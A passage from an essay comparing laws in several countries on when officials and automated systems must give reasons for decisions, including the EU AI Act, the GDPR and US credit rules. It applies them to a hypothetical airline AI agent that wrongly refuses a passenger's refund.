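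Cane also speculates that duties to give reasons have spread in England and Australia over the past 50 years because they are a relatively easy response to growing distrust of politicians. AI companies face plenty of distrust too, and having agents explain every action would be an easy way to respond. The honesty of that response would depend on how well the reasons matched what the agent did.

### Standard wording and the courts' answer to it

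A common complaint about general duties to give reasons is that they produce boilerplate, standard wording that fits many cases without explaining any of them. An official with hundreds of refusals to write has a strong incentive to use the same sentence in all of them. A duty that any statement could satisfy would make this worse.

Courts check whether the reasons address the particular case. In *Belasri* (1981), which concerned an expulsion from France, the Conseil d'État held that the person must be able to learn the reasons from reading the decision alone. The EU's Court of Justice took the same approach in *Elf Aquitaine v Commission* (2011). The European Commission had fined Elf Aquitaine for its subsidiary's part in a cartel. Elf had argued in detail that it did not control the subsidiary's conduct, and the Commission replied with assertions. The Court found them repetitive and lacking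 in detail, and annulled the decision against Elf.

Standard wording can still be acceptable. *Papiers peints* allows brief reasons for cases that follow a settled line of decisions, and a thousand passengers who really did change their plans could reasonably receive the same sentence. The wording becomes a problem when it doesn't address a point somebody has raised. An operator could check for this by comparing replies to customers who dispute a fact with replies to those who don't.

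American judges began reviewing new regulations more strictly in the 1960s and 1970s, demanding much fuller explanations, and Cane reports that many observers think this made rule-making intolerably slow. More recent studies have challenged that view. For individual decisions, Asimow would let the level of detail depend on the stakes, the complexity of the issues and the agency's caseload. He would require no particular procedure for a decision as small as a forest ranger's choice of who gets the last campsite.

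A more serious limit is that a specific reason can still be false. Courts respond to boilerplate mostly by testing what Brandes calls *adequacy*, which is whether a record is specific enough to use, not whether it is true. That test would catch an agent that told every passenger "our policy does not allow a refund", but not one that falsely told Marta that she had changed her plans.

Courts can sometimes check a stated reason against other evidence. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce voting-rights law. The Supreme Court compared this with evidence of how he had made the decision and concluded that the reason was contrived. The written reason gave the judges a claim to test, but they needed the other evidence to see that it was false. For an AI agent, that evidence would have to come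 from the action log and from rerunning the case with changed facts.

None of these laws came with a measurement of whether officials who must give reasons make fewer mistakes. Asimow expects reasons to improve decisions, which seems plausible, but he says there is no guarantee that the procedures he recommends will make decisions more accurate. The legal record does support the more modest conclusion that large administrations can give reasons by default for unfavourable decisions, and that people who receive them can challenge a decision without first having to find out its basis.

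The legal systems disagree most about late reasons, and their approaches don't transfer easily to AI agents. The German and French tolerance for late reasons makes sense if officials would only reissue an annulled decision with better paperwork. Reconsideration by an agent costs an airline very little, so the airline could follow a rule as strict as *Chenery*. But if the same model reads the same file, it may well repeat its mistake and write a more persuasive reason for it. A strict rule would help Marta only if the reconsideration included something new, such as her own account of the cancelled flight or a person with the power to change the result.

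### What the German exception implies for high-volume agents

The German exception for bulk and automated decisions is a poor precedent for an operator who wants to explain none of its agent's actions, even if the agent takes a million a month. The exception has always required that reasons be unnecessary in the individual case, and a system that can make a decision can now usually produce an explanation with it.

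The legal system that makes this exception also limits what machines may decide. Under section 35a of the Act, an authority can fully automate a decision only if a legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or room for judgement. Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer found only a few examples in practice, such as public broadcasting fee notices and vehicle registrations. The authority must also consider relevant facts that a person supplies and the automatic process would miss. In tax cases, people can use a special section of the return to have an official look at their case. An AI agent that interprets a passenger's messages and decides what caused a missed flight is making the kind of judgement that section 35a does not let authorities fully automate.

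An agent doesn't need to give reasons when it confirms that it has moved Marta to the window seat she asked for. Refusals are harder, because the agent has to predict whether the recipient will understand without an explanation, and it bases that prediction on the same beliefs that led it to refuse. The airline's agent mistakenly believed that Marta had changed her plans, so it would naturally have assumed that she knew this and needed no explanation.

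An operator could reduce this risk by deciding in advance which classes of action go unexplained, so that the agent does not choose case by case. It could also let people ask for reasons afterwards. The Dutch exception includes this right. Germany's social security code has much the same exception for bulk and automated decisions, but the person affected can demand written reasons within a year. An operator could offer the same right if it kept its records for as long as people were allowed to ask.

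## Law that gives reasons only to those who ask

South Africa's Constitution entitles people to written reasons when an official decision harms their rights, but the statute that implements this requires them to ask first. Kenya and Australia have similar statutes. Under English case law, officials need not explain a decision unless fairness or a particular law requires it. In these systems, asking is often the normal way to get a reason, whereas Dutch law treats it as a fallback.

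### South Africa and Kenya

Section 5 of the *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* gives people 90 days to request written reasons for an official action that has "materially and adversely affected" their rights. The 90 days start when they learned of the action or could reasonably have been expected to learn of it. The authority then has 90 days to give adequate reasons in writing. If it doesn't and the person goes to court, the judges must presume that the authority acted without good reason unless it proves otherwise.

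Someone who challenges a decision ordinarily has to show what is wrong with it, which is hard without knowing the reasons for it. The presumption shifts that burden to the authority that withheld its reasons. The decision can still stand if the authority brings evidence of a good reason. The presumption applies only in court, so it does little for people who can't afford to sue.

Suppose the airline were a South African public body and ignored Marta's request. A judge would presume that it had no good reason to refuse the refund, and the airline would have to prove that she changed her plans, which she didn't. But if it replied on time with its false reason, the presumption probably wouldn't arise. An AI agent would rarely miss the deadline, so the rule would put much less pressure on the airline than on an overworked welfare office, which may well miss it. Marta would do better with section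 6, which lets a court set aside an action that has no rational connection to the information the authority had, but she would need to see the airline's records to use it.

According to the Department of Justice and Constitutional Development's *Promotion of Administrative Justice Act Learner Workbook*, "adequate" reasons need not convince the reader, but they must explain the action in enough detail and in language the reader understands. Copying out the relevant section of the law is not enough.

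Only a person "who has not been given reasons" can ask for them. According to the workbook, this rule is meant to encourage officials to give reasons without waiting for a request. An official who puts the reasons in the first letter avoids a later request and the risk of missing the deadline. The department's short guide, *Reasons*, adds that giving reasons immediately can sometimes settle a dispute at the start.

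However, section 5 does not specify how good those first reasons must be before a person loses the right to ask. An official could send one line of boilerplate and treat the matter as closed. The workbook tells advice organisations to write again if the reasons are inadequate, and the presumption covers inadequate reasons as well as missing ones. But a person without an adviser might easily give up.

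Section 5 also lets an authority choose to give reasons by default. The authority can ask the justice minister to publish a list of actions that it will explain automatically, and the minister has 14 days to do so at the authority's expense. Because neither the public nor the minister acting alone can add a class of decisions under this provision, the authorities with the most to hide are the least likely to list theirs.

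Section 6 of Kenya's Fair Administrative Action Act, as reproduced on the legal website Sheriaplex, contains much the same presumption as the South African Act. It also lets an authority withhold reasons when this is "reasonable and justifiable", as long as it tells the person it is doing so. The time limit for an answer is apparently shorter, at 30 days, although the website's text omits the unit ("within thirty after receiving the request"). People can also ask for relevant documents, which would probably help Marta more than the reasons, because the airline's own record of the cancelled flight would disprove what it told her.

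### Australia

In *Public Service Board of New South Wales v Osmond* (1986), a public servant had lost an appeal over a promotion, and the board would not tell him why. The High Court of Australia held that the common law, which judges develop case by case, imposes no general duty on officials to explain their decisions, and that parliament would have to create one.

The federal parliament had already done so for many decisions. Under section 13 of the *Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977*, people who are entitled to challenge a decision in court can request a written statement of the findings on important questions of fact, the evidence for those findings and the reasons for the decision. The official has 28 days to supply it.

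The duty to refer to evidence would help Marta most. The airline would have to identify the evidence that she changed her plans, and it has none. An agent could invent some, but Marta or an auditor could look up the message or booking record it cited and discover the mistake.

If the person received the decision in writing, the official can refuse a request made more than 28 days later. For other decisions, the person must ask within a reasonable time. An official who refuses a late request must explain the refusal within 14 days. If a statement of reasons is inadequate, a court can order a fuller one.

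The Australian Act deals with boilerplate better than the South African one. An official's earlier explanation of a decision ends the right to ask for reasons only if it included the findings, the evidence and the reasons. But the Act excludes whole classes of decisions, such as those about the administration of criminal justice. The Administrative Review Council's *Review of the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act* (1991) recommended repealing the schedule that lists many of these exclusions. The council thought anyone who can challenge a decision under the Act should be entitled to the reasons for it. The schedule was still part of the Act in 2023.

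Officials can also leave out certain information about other people, such as trade secrets or facts that somebody supplied in confidence. If the omission would make the statement false or misleading, they need not provide a statement, but they must tell the person why. This would be a sensible rule for an agent, which might otherwise leave out the decisive fact and give an explanation that seems complete.

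Australian tax law shows how withholding reasons can create disputes. In 2021, the commissioner of taxation had no statutory duty to explain an amended tax assessment until the taxpayer started a tribunal case, according to *When is the Commissioner of Taxation required to give a taxpayer reasons*, an article by Thomas, Payne and colleagues from the tax ombudsman's office. They warn that people may start cases just to learn the reasons and then drop them, but don't measure how often this happens. The tax office often gives reasons voluntarily. The commissioner could change those reasons during a dispute, while the taxpayer normally had to keep to the grounds in the original objection.

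Many federal decisions can go to a tribunal, which can replace a decision with a better one. According to the Attorney-General's *Administrative Review Tribunal Rules 2024 Explanatory Statement* (2024), a new tribunal was due to replace the Administrative Appeals Tribunal on 14 October 2024. The right to request reasons has changed little. Under the old system, people had 28 days to ask for reasons and decision-makers had 28 days to answer (Queensland Law Handbook, 2022), and the *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* keeps both limits. If the answer is missing or inadequate, the person can complain to the tribunal about that without challenging the decision. Under the tribunal's 2024 rules, people who ask for reasons generally have 28 days to seek a review after receiving the reasons or a written refusal to give them.

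The 2024 Act would also help somebody in Jonas's position. Decision-makers must take reasonable steps to notify anyone whose interests a decision affects, and to tell them about any right of review. If Jonas then asked for reasons, the decision-maker could remove information about Marta from the statement, provided it told him that it had done so and why. However, the cancellation would remain valid even if nobody notified him.

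### England and the Privy Council

English judges have also refused to impose a general duty to give reasons, but they have made important exceptions. In *R v Secretary of State for the Home Department, ex parte Doody* (1993), four prisoners serving mandatory life sentences wanted to know how the Home Secretary had decided the minimum time each must spend in prison. The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, held that he had to give reasons. Lord Mustill argued that Parliament expects ministers to use their powers fairly, and that people usually can't argue their case without knowing what counts against them.

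Soon afterwards, in *R v Higher Education Funding Council, ex parte Institute of Dental Surgery*, a court held that a funding body did not have to explain the research rating it had given a dental institute. The judges saw the rating as a matter of academic judgement. They would have required reasons if the decision had affected something as important as personal liberty, or had seemed odd enough to need explaining. An airline could automate the test for oddness by requiring a reason whenever a refusal conflicts with another record.

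The Privy Council, a court in London that hears final appeals from several Commonwealth countries, warned of the dangers of a general duty to give reasons in *Yonggao Pan v Minister of National Security (Trinidad and Tobago)* (2024). Pan, a Chinese engineer facing deportation from Trinidad and Tobago, argued that the minister had to give him reasons because a statute there lets people request them for decisions that harm them. The judges disagreed, saying that this reading could "cause chaos in routine administrative decision-making" because people could demand reasons for decisions that normally need none. They held that the statute only helps people obtain reasons they already have a right to, for example because fairness requires them. A person must also get permission to bring a court case before a judge can order reasons under the statute.

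The judges offered no figures to support either their fear of chaos or their view that giving reasons concentrates the mind and may improve decisions. South Africa has had the broader duty for more than 20 years, and the evidence there suggests officials are more likely to neglect such a duty than be overwhelmed by it.

Pan lost partly because the judges thought he already had adequate reasons. His deportation order was a standard form that quoted the relevant parts of immigration law, including provisions about people who had been in prison or had overstayed their permits. He knew whether those descriptions fitted him, so he could dispute them without further explanation. Marta likewise knows whether she changed her plans. But if the airline told Jonas that it cancelled his seat because Marta missed her flight, he could not tell whether this was true. An agent may therefore need to give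 more detail to people it has never dealt with than to its own customers.

Some English tribunals provide full written reasons only on request. Under procedure rules from 2008, a person who appeals about welfare benefits can receive a brief notice of the decision and then has a month to request a written statement of reasons. The tribunal should send the statement within another month, or as soon as practicable after that.

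Officials may fail to give reasons less often than the lack of a general duty suggests. Bell (2019), in *Reason-Giving in Administrative Law*, studied 119 court challenges from 2014 to 2018 about missing or inadequate reasons. Officials had rarely given no reasons at all, and most people complained that the reasons they received were inadequate. Bell attributes this partly to statutes that require reasons for particular decisions and partly to the growing use of general policy statements. Doubts about how much a general duty would add also help explain why judges have not created one.

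But this sample includes only disputes that reached a court. It leaves out people who never learned of a decision, and disputes that ended when an authority sent its reasons in reply to a lawyer's letter. Refusals to explain could therefore be more common outside court than the study suggests.

### Who asks, and how long they wait

It is hard to find out how many people use their right to request reasons, partly because authorities may not keep track. The Public Service Commission's *Compliance with the Promotion of Administrative Justice Act, 2000* (2006) found that departments in South Africa's Northern Cape province passed requests for reasons to compliance officers, but in most cases these officers could find no audit trail. Without one, a department could not count its requests or show that it had met the 90-day limit.

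The commission describes its study as a rapid assessment and not a scientific exercise. It collected about 50 questionnaires from each of four public bodies. The share of respondents who had never heard of the Act was 96 per cent at the national Department of Home Affairs, 86 per cent at a provincial department in Limpopo, 60 per cent in the city of Cape Town and 50 per cent at a department in the Northern Cape. The commission attributes the lower figures in Cape Town and the Northern Cape to the training provided there. Training may explain less of the difference than the commission thinks, since Cape Town staff who knew of the Act more often mentioned websites and e-mails. People had also often taken the city to court, which gave it another reason to follow proper procedures.

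The Act requires officials to tell people they can request reasons, but officials who have never heard of the Act are unlikely to do so. Others may prefer to keep quiet. Staff in Limpopo did not tell people they could appeal against decisions because they did not want to "ask for trouble".

The commission also interviewed 12 people from organisations that help citizens deal with the government. Eleven knew of the Act, but only two had found it useful in their work. Some organisations preferred to contact departments directly, and some respondents thought people were afraid of reprisals. The commission found wide agreement that 90 days was an "excessive" wait for an answer. It urged the government to consider shortening the limit, but the Act still allows 90 days.

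Officials who handled welfare applications in Limpopo told the interviewers that the SocPen computer system made the decisions and that officials only managed and communicated them. The commission called this a misconception but accepted that it had a reasonable basis in practice, perhaps because the system produced standard letters. Airline staff could easily come to see an AI agent the same way. If nobody at the airline thinks they are responsible for refusing Marta's refund, she may struggle to find anyone who can explain the refusal.

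An example in the South African workbook shows how people who don't receive notice of a decision can lose time to request reasons for it. Three people apply for child-support grants and an official refuses all of them, but two of the letters get lost in the post. Ms Peacock phones the department in mid-September, learns of the refusal and has until mid-December to request reasons. Mr Zondi, who is busy with his patients and a new child, doesn't phone until the end of November. His deadline is also mid-December, because he could reasonably have been expected to find out when Ms Peacock did, so he has about two weeks to ask instead of three months.

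People may also not know that they can challenge a decision. The Administrative Review Council's *Access to Administrative Review by Members of Australia's Ethnic Communities* (1991) reported that many people did not know that review bodies existed. The survey is old and did not measure requests for reasons, but people who don't know they can challenge a decision have less reason to ask why it was made.

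Australia's National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled people, promises to explain a decision within 28 days of a request. Its *Participant Service Guarantee* reports that it met this limit 94 per cent of the time in the September 2026 quarter. A large public body can evidently answer most requests on time, but the figure doesn't measure how accurate or useful the explanations were.

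Nobody seems to have published good figures on what these statements cost to prepare, or on how people who ask for them differ from those who don't. An airline could collect both quite easily by recording the staff time spent on each request and comparing the customers who ask with all those it has refused, for example by language or age. If customers who speak the airline's main language ask far more often than others with similar refusals, its request system is probably failing the others.

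### Writing reasons after the request

Giving reasons only on request lets an authority concentrate on decisions that somebody cares about. It can also produce better explanations. An Australian statement given on request must set out findings and evidence, while an American agency that denies an application usually needs to give only a brief statement of its grounds. Officials could hardly write an Australian-style statement for each of a million decisions, but they could for the few thousand that people question.

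The disadvantage is that officials may write these statements when they already expect a dispute. The Australian Act of 1977 requires them to "prepare the statement" after they receive a request, so they need not have written anything earlier. *Hearsay*, a journal for Australian barristers, notes that the statement often becomes the "centrepiece" of a court case. The law firm Clayton Utz, in *Public law essentials 06 statements of reasons*, advises officials that an appropriately drafted statement may protect their decision. This advice is sensible and probably leads to clearer statements, but it also gives officials a motive to describe the decision they should have made. American courts generally refuse to uphold a decision on reasons that an agency thought of afterwards.

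The South African workbook contains a fictional letter in which an official refuses a disability grant to a woman who uses a wheelchair. The official knows a man in a wheelchair who calls himself "differently abled", and concludes that the law does not allow grants for such people. He also complains about dishonest applicants and a missed holiday. Readers of the workbook have to identify the faults and write a better version. The original letter is dreadful, but it seems to give the official's real reasons for refusing the grant, and those would give the woman an excellent case in court. She would be worse off if the official improved the letter but not the decision.

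The person who answers a request may not be the person who made the decision. When an official leaves a post, section 17 of the Australian Act treats the successor as having made the decision, so the successor would presumably have to explain it. The South African workbook considers cases where the official has died or a fire has destroyed the file. In those cases, a court can't force anyone to give reasons, but it can hear other evidence about whether the decision should stand.

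Airlines could face the same problem whenever they replace an AI model. If Marta's airline switches models after refusing her refund but before receiving her complaint, the new model will have to explain a decision it did not make.

The write-and-file design would avoid much of this difficulty. Human officials would lose most of the work they save by waiting for a request, because writing the reasons is much of the work. This matters less for an AI agent, which can write them with little effort.

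## Rules for automated decisions that combine both approaches

Laws for human officials mostly deal with a single document, the statement of reasons, and settle whether officials must send it unprompted or only on request. For automated decisions, lawmakers have tended to split this duty into parts. They often require organisations to keep records, and usually to tell people that a machine is making or influencing decisions. They disagree mainly about whether organisations should explain individual decisions by default or only on request. The main examples come from Canada, the European Union, the United Kingdom, France and the United States.

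| Rule | What the organisation must keep | What it tells people unasked | What it tells people who ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canadian directive, lowest impact | A record of decisions | How the system works in general | No separate right |
| Canadian directive, higher impact | A record of decisions | The reasons for each denial | No separate right |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Automatic logs, for at least six months | That a high-risk system is in use | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
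| EU data protection law (GDPR) | No specific log | That it makes automated decisions, and their general logic | How it used the person's own data |
| UK Article 22C | No specific log | Information about the decision | A human review |
| French administrative code | No specific log | That the decision relies on an algorithm | The algorithm's rules and how they applied |
| US Regulation B | The credit application file | The reasons for a refusal, or the right to request them | The reasons, if the lender has not already given them |

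### Canada

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in April 2019. It applies to federal departments that use software, whether simple sets of rules or machine learning, to make administrative decisions or help officials make them. Before using a system, a department fills in a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels. Level I decisions have little effect and are easy to reverse, while Level IV decisions have very serious effects that are often permanent.

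At Level I, the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* only requires a department to publish a general explanation of common results, covering the data, the criteria and the main factors. At Levels II, III and IV, the department must also explain any decision that denies a benefit or service or involves regulatory action. This explanation must accompany the decision, be in plain language, and give the main factors behind the decision and any way to challenge it. Departments must document their systems' decisions at every level.

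The Treasury Board has since amended the directive. In its proposal, the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), the Board left the boundary between Levels I and II unchanged but asked for more detail in individual explanations, such as the weights of certain factors and how officials used the system's output.

Canada originally planned to give many of these explanations only on request. An early draft, in the Government of Canada's *How should I implement an Automated Decision System?*, required an explanation on request for decisions at Levels I and II, and with the decision at Levels III and IV. By November 2018, according to the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Canada Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, only Level II explanations still depended on a request, because a page of frequently asked questions was enough at Level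 I. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) has no on-request tier and treats Level II like the levels above it.

The 2021 text also limited individual explanations to denials and regulatory actions. Earlier versions had required one for every decision at Levels III and IV, including favorable ones. This seems a good trade, because people who get what they asked for rarely need an explanation, and people refused at Level II no longer have to know that they can ask for one. It works less well for someone like Jonas, who can lose out from an action that nobody thinks of as a denial.

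Bitar, Hall and Deshaies noted in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the directive required a "meaningful explanation" without defining one. The 2023 text added a list of what an explanation should include, in line with their proposals. They also found that departments had published only five impact assessments since the directive took effect, and suggested several causes, including the pandemic and the directive's exclusion of older systems. The Treasury Board Secretariat had not disciplined anyone under the directive, so these requirements are better evidence of what officials thought reasonable than of what people received.

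Oddly, the questionnaire could also let a department avoid explaining individual decisions partly by building a system that can explain them. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* assigns up to 169 points for risk, and a system that scores no more than 25 per cent is at Level I, where those explanations aren't required. It separately assigns up to 75 points for precautions, including some for audit trails and for reasons that the system produces. A department with at least 80 per cent of those points can deduct 15 per cent from its risk score. A system that scores 48 points for risk, or 28 per cent, would be at Level II, but with enough precautions its score would fall to 40.8, or 24 per cent, which is Level I.

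Level I also includes systems that affect people indirectly. One of the Government of Canada's published *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* covers software that helps staff prioritise active claims. The software scored 30 points and was rated Level I. Someone whose claim waits longer because of this prioritisation could read a general description of the system but would not learn why their own claim was waiting.

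### The EU AI Act

The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its heaviest duties apply to high-risk systems, including many that screen job applicants, score people's credit or assess claims for public benefits. Annex III's list of uses does not include airline refunds, so these provisions would not help Marta.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to log events automatically throughout its life. Article 19 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to keep the logs it controls. Article 26(6) puts the same duty on the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. Both must keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise.

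For most systems, Article 12 states the purposes of the logs and lets the developer choose their contents. The logs must record events that help people spot risks and substantial changes to the system, follow its performance after it goes on sale, and monitor it in use. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watch list. Logs for these systems must contain at least the start and end time of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the identity of the people who verified the result.

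None of these articles requires a log to include reasons. A recruitment system could comply by recording that it received an application at 14:02 and ranked it 212th at 14:03. An auditor could use that entry to find the application and perhaps rerun it, but the rejected applicant would learn little from it.

The applicant has to rely on Article 86, the *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. It covers decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most of the high-risk systems in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article sets no deadline for the answer, and it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right.

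People can ask for an explanation only if they know about the system, so Article 26(11) requires deployers to tell them when an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions about them. *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025), from the Research Institute - Digital Human Rights Center, gives businesses in Austria two model letters, one telling people about the right to an explanation and one answering a request. Such templates could help a small firm remember what to include, though they also make boilerplate easier to send.

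Together, these rules require a log by default and an explanation on request. They don't require the deployer to record a reason at the time of the decision, although it may choose to. If somebody requests an explanation after eight months, the deployer may already have lawfully deleted the log, and whoever answers would have to reconstruct the decision without it. A careful deployer would keep its logs for as long as it expects to receive such requests.

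### When the AI Act's duties start

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Commission proposed a delay in November 2025, and the resulting law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before that deadline. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) calls it the first formal set of amendments to the act and the postponement its most consequential change. The rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems such as recruitment software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The later date is why the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) gives 2028 as the year the act takes full effect.

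These dates cover the logging articles, which are all in the act's chapter on high-risk systems. The start date for Article 86 is less clear. It is in a different chapter, and the act's general start date was 2 August 2026. But the right it grants depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for classifying systems are in the postponed chapter. A company could plausibly argue that nobody can use Article 86 before December 2027. A person refused a job before then could argue that the right already applies, and a court may have to decide.

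### Access to the logic of a decision under the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 2018 and does bind private airlines. It has special rules for decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Articles 13 and 14 require the organisation to tell people that it makes such decisions and to give "meaningful information about the logic involved". It normally does this in a privacy notice, before there is any decision to explain. Article 15 lets a person ask for the same kind of information later. The organisation ordinarily has a month to answer and can take two more for complex requests.

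For years, lawyers disagreed about whether Article 15 entitled people to an explanation of their own case or only to a general description. The Court of Justice largely settled this in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check, and an Austrian court had found that the credit agency owed the customer more information. Clyde & Co's *ECJ Ruling on Automated Decision-Making and Data Subject Access* (2025) explains that the court enforcing that judgment then had to decide what the information should contain. That court also observed that the agency had given the customer information suggesting good credit, which contradicted the refusal.

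The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the organisation must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over the algorithm is not enough, because few people could understand it. The judges suggested that it might be adequate to give a *counterfactual* explanation, which tells the person how far different data would have changed the result (for example, "with two fewer missed payments, you would have passed").

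The agency had also argued that its method was a trade secret. Under the ruling, an organisation that claims this must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. CMS's *CJEU landmark ruling on the right of access and automated decision-making* (2025) takes the judgment to mean that businesses should explain the algorithm rather than disclose it.

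An accurate explanation may be hard to produce. Tech Policy Press' *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR* discusses two popular methods, LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to a result without looking inside the model. These estimates become less reliable as models grow more complex, and they can give people misplaced trust in the explanation. Counterfactuals have an advantage because a regulator can test them by having the lender change the number of missed payments and rerun the application.

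### The United Kingdom and France

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since rewritten the part on automated decisions. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* allows organisations to make most significant decisions without a human, as long as they provide the safeguards in the new Article 22C. They must give the person information about the decision and enable them to comment on it, contest it and have a human intervene.

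Article 22C does not mention reasons, so "information about decisions" might mean an explanation or only a message that a machine has refused a refund. Ministers can add requirements by regulation, including rules about when people must receive the information. The ICO, the UK regulator, was still revising its advice when it published *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the effects of its new guidance. People can still use the UK version of the access right to ask about the logic of a decision.

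The same act lets the police and other law enforcement bodies withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but they must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. An airline could do something similar when it suspects fraud. If telling a passenger why its AI agent refused a refund would help fraudsters, the airline could have a member of staff decide the case again.

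France introduced its rule in the Digital Republic Act of 2016. When a public body bases an individual decision on an algorithm, the decision must include a notice stating the algorithm's purpose and how to ask for its rules. If the person asks, the body must explain, in terms the person can understand, how far the algorithm contributed to the decision and what operations it carried out. The body must also identify the data used, their sources, and the settings and any weights applied to the person's case. Since July 2020, a fully automated decision has been void if it lacks the notice.

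These duties add to the ordinary French duty to give reasons for unfavourable decisions, so somebody refused a benefit can read the reasons first and ask how the algorithm works if those reasons look wrong. This suits people who want to know why they were refused, most of whom will never need a list of the algorithm's weights.

A duty to explain on request can also restrict which systems an organisation may use. In 2018, France's Constitutional Council held that a public body must be able to explain to the person affected, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm handled their case. A public body therefore cannot base a decision entirely on an algorithm that revises its own rules without the body's control and approval. A language model does not usually revise itself while in use, but it has billions of weights, and listing them would not explain the decision on Marta's refund. A French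 public body that let such a model decide cases alone would probably struggle to meet the standard.

Parliament made an exception for universities that use algorithms to rank applicants. The Constitutional Council accepted it in 2020 but required each university to publish its criteria once admissions were over, including how far it had used an algorithm. Rejected applicants can also ask about the criteria and the academic reasons for their rejection.

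### American credit law and the lender's choice

Regulation B implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which prohibits discrimination in lending. It lets lenders give reasons for a refusal either by default or on request. A lender that refuses a consumer's application must send a notice within 30 days of receiving the complete application. Under section 1002.9, the notice must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant that they have a right to them. An applicant who is told only of this right has 60 days to ask for the reasons, and the lender then has 30 days to reply.

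The choice affects when the applicant learns the reasons, but not the standard those reasons must meet. They must be specific and include the principal ones. It is not enough for a lender to write that the applicant failed to meet its internal standards or fell short of the required score. Under the official commentary, now maintained by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the reasons must also accurately describe the factors the lender considered. If the age of a car was a principal reason for refusing a loan, the lender must disclose that, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to their ability to repay. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help.

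It also suggests a way to select reasons from a credit score. The lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who only just passed, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income, 10 for time in their job and 5 for payment history, and people who only just pass average 35, 12 and 30. The shortfalls are 15, 2 and 25. The lender would give payment history as the first reason and income as the second, and could leave out time in the job because it hardly mattered.

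This method works because a traditional credit score is a sum of points. An AI agent that reads messages and looks up bookings does not usually add up points, so there are no shortfalls to compare. The airline could still adopt the underlying rule that the stated reason must be what drove the decision, but it would need another way to identify that reason, such as a counterfactual test.

For business loans, the rule depends on the applicant's size. A company with annual revenue above $1 million normally gets a written statement of reasons only if it asks for one within 60 days. This makes sense if larger companies are more likely to know their rights and to have someone to exercise them.

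The choice in section 1002.9 long predates AI and remains in the regulation. In November 2025, the Bureau proposed substantial changes to Regulation B, but these concerned discouragement of applicants, special lending programmes and how to prove discrimination.

There seem to be no published figures on which option lenders prefer, but other law probably pushes them towards giving reasons immediately. When a lender relies on a credit score to refuse an application, the Fair Credit Reporting Act already requires it to disclose the score and the key factors that lowered it. A lender that must send those factors anyway saves little by withholding its reasons until asked, although the factors and the reasons can differ. With more data, researchers could compare how many applicants ask for reasons and how many errors they find at lenders that chose differently under the same law.

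### Marta and Jonas under two of these regimes

Suppose a Canadian federal department ran the airline. The agent would probably be at Level I or II, since the decision concerns a refund of a few hundred euros, and Marta's chances would depend heavily on which. At Level I, she could read a general explanation online, perhaps that the system refuses refunds to passengers who change their plans. She would know that this shouldn't apply to her, but not that the agent had applied it to her. At Level II, the refusal itself would have to include the main factors, so she would see "change of plan" the same evening.

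Jonas's position is less certain. The general requirements in the 2023 text call for explanations to "affected individuals", but its detailed table refers to "the client". The 2024 proposal uses "clients" in both places. Jonas could argue that, as a passenger, he is a client and that cancelling his seat denied him a service. Someone who had paid for Jonas's ticket but was not a passenger would find this harder to argue.

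If the real airline is in the EU, the GDPR applies to it. Marta has to show that the refusal affected her significantly. The customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* had lost only a €10-a-month phone contract, which is encouraging for Marta, but the judges did not set a threshold. She must also show that the agent decided alone. If she succeeds, the airline has to tell her how it used her data. A counterfactual answer would probably expose the mistake immediately: "If our records had given the cause as a cancellation by the airline, you would have received a refund."

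She may not need that answer, because Article 15 of the GDPR also entitles people to a copy of their personal data, whether or not a machine made the decision. The entry "change of plan" is information about Marta, so she should be able to get it through an ordinary request for her data. She could therefore find the error even if the airline's explanation were vague or its staff had approved the refusal.

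Jonas can make the same kind of request because the airline holds his data too, but its reply would have to protect Marta's privacy. The time limit helps neither of them. A reply after a month might get Marta her refund, but by then Jonas will have needed another way home.

### Where an agent's small actions fall outside the rules

Nearly all of these rules apply to a decision, an event with an outcome that someone can identify and dispute. An agent's work consists of many smaller actions, such as reading a message, choosing a search term or filling in a field. In Marta's case, the damage came from an entry in one field, which was not itself a refusal.

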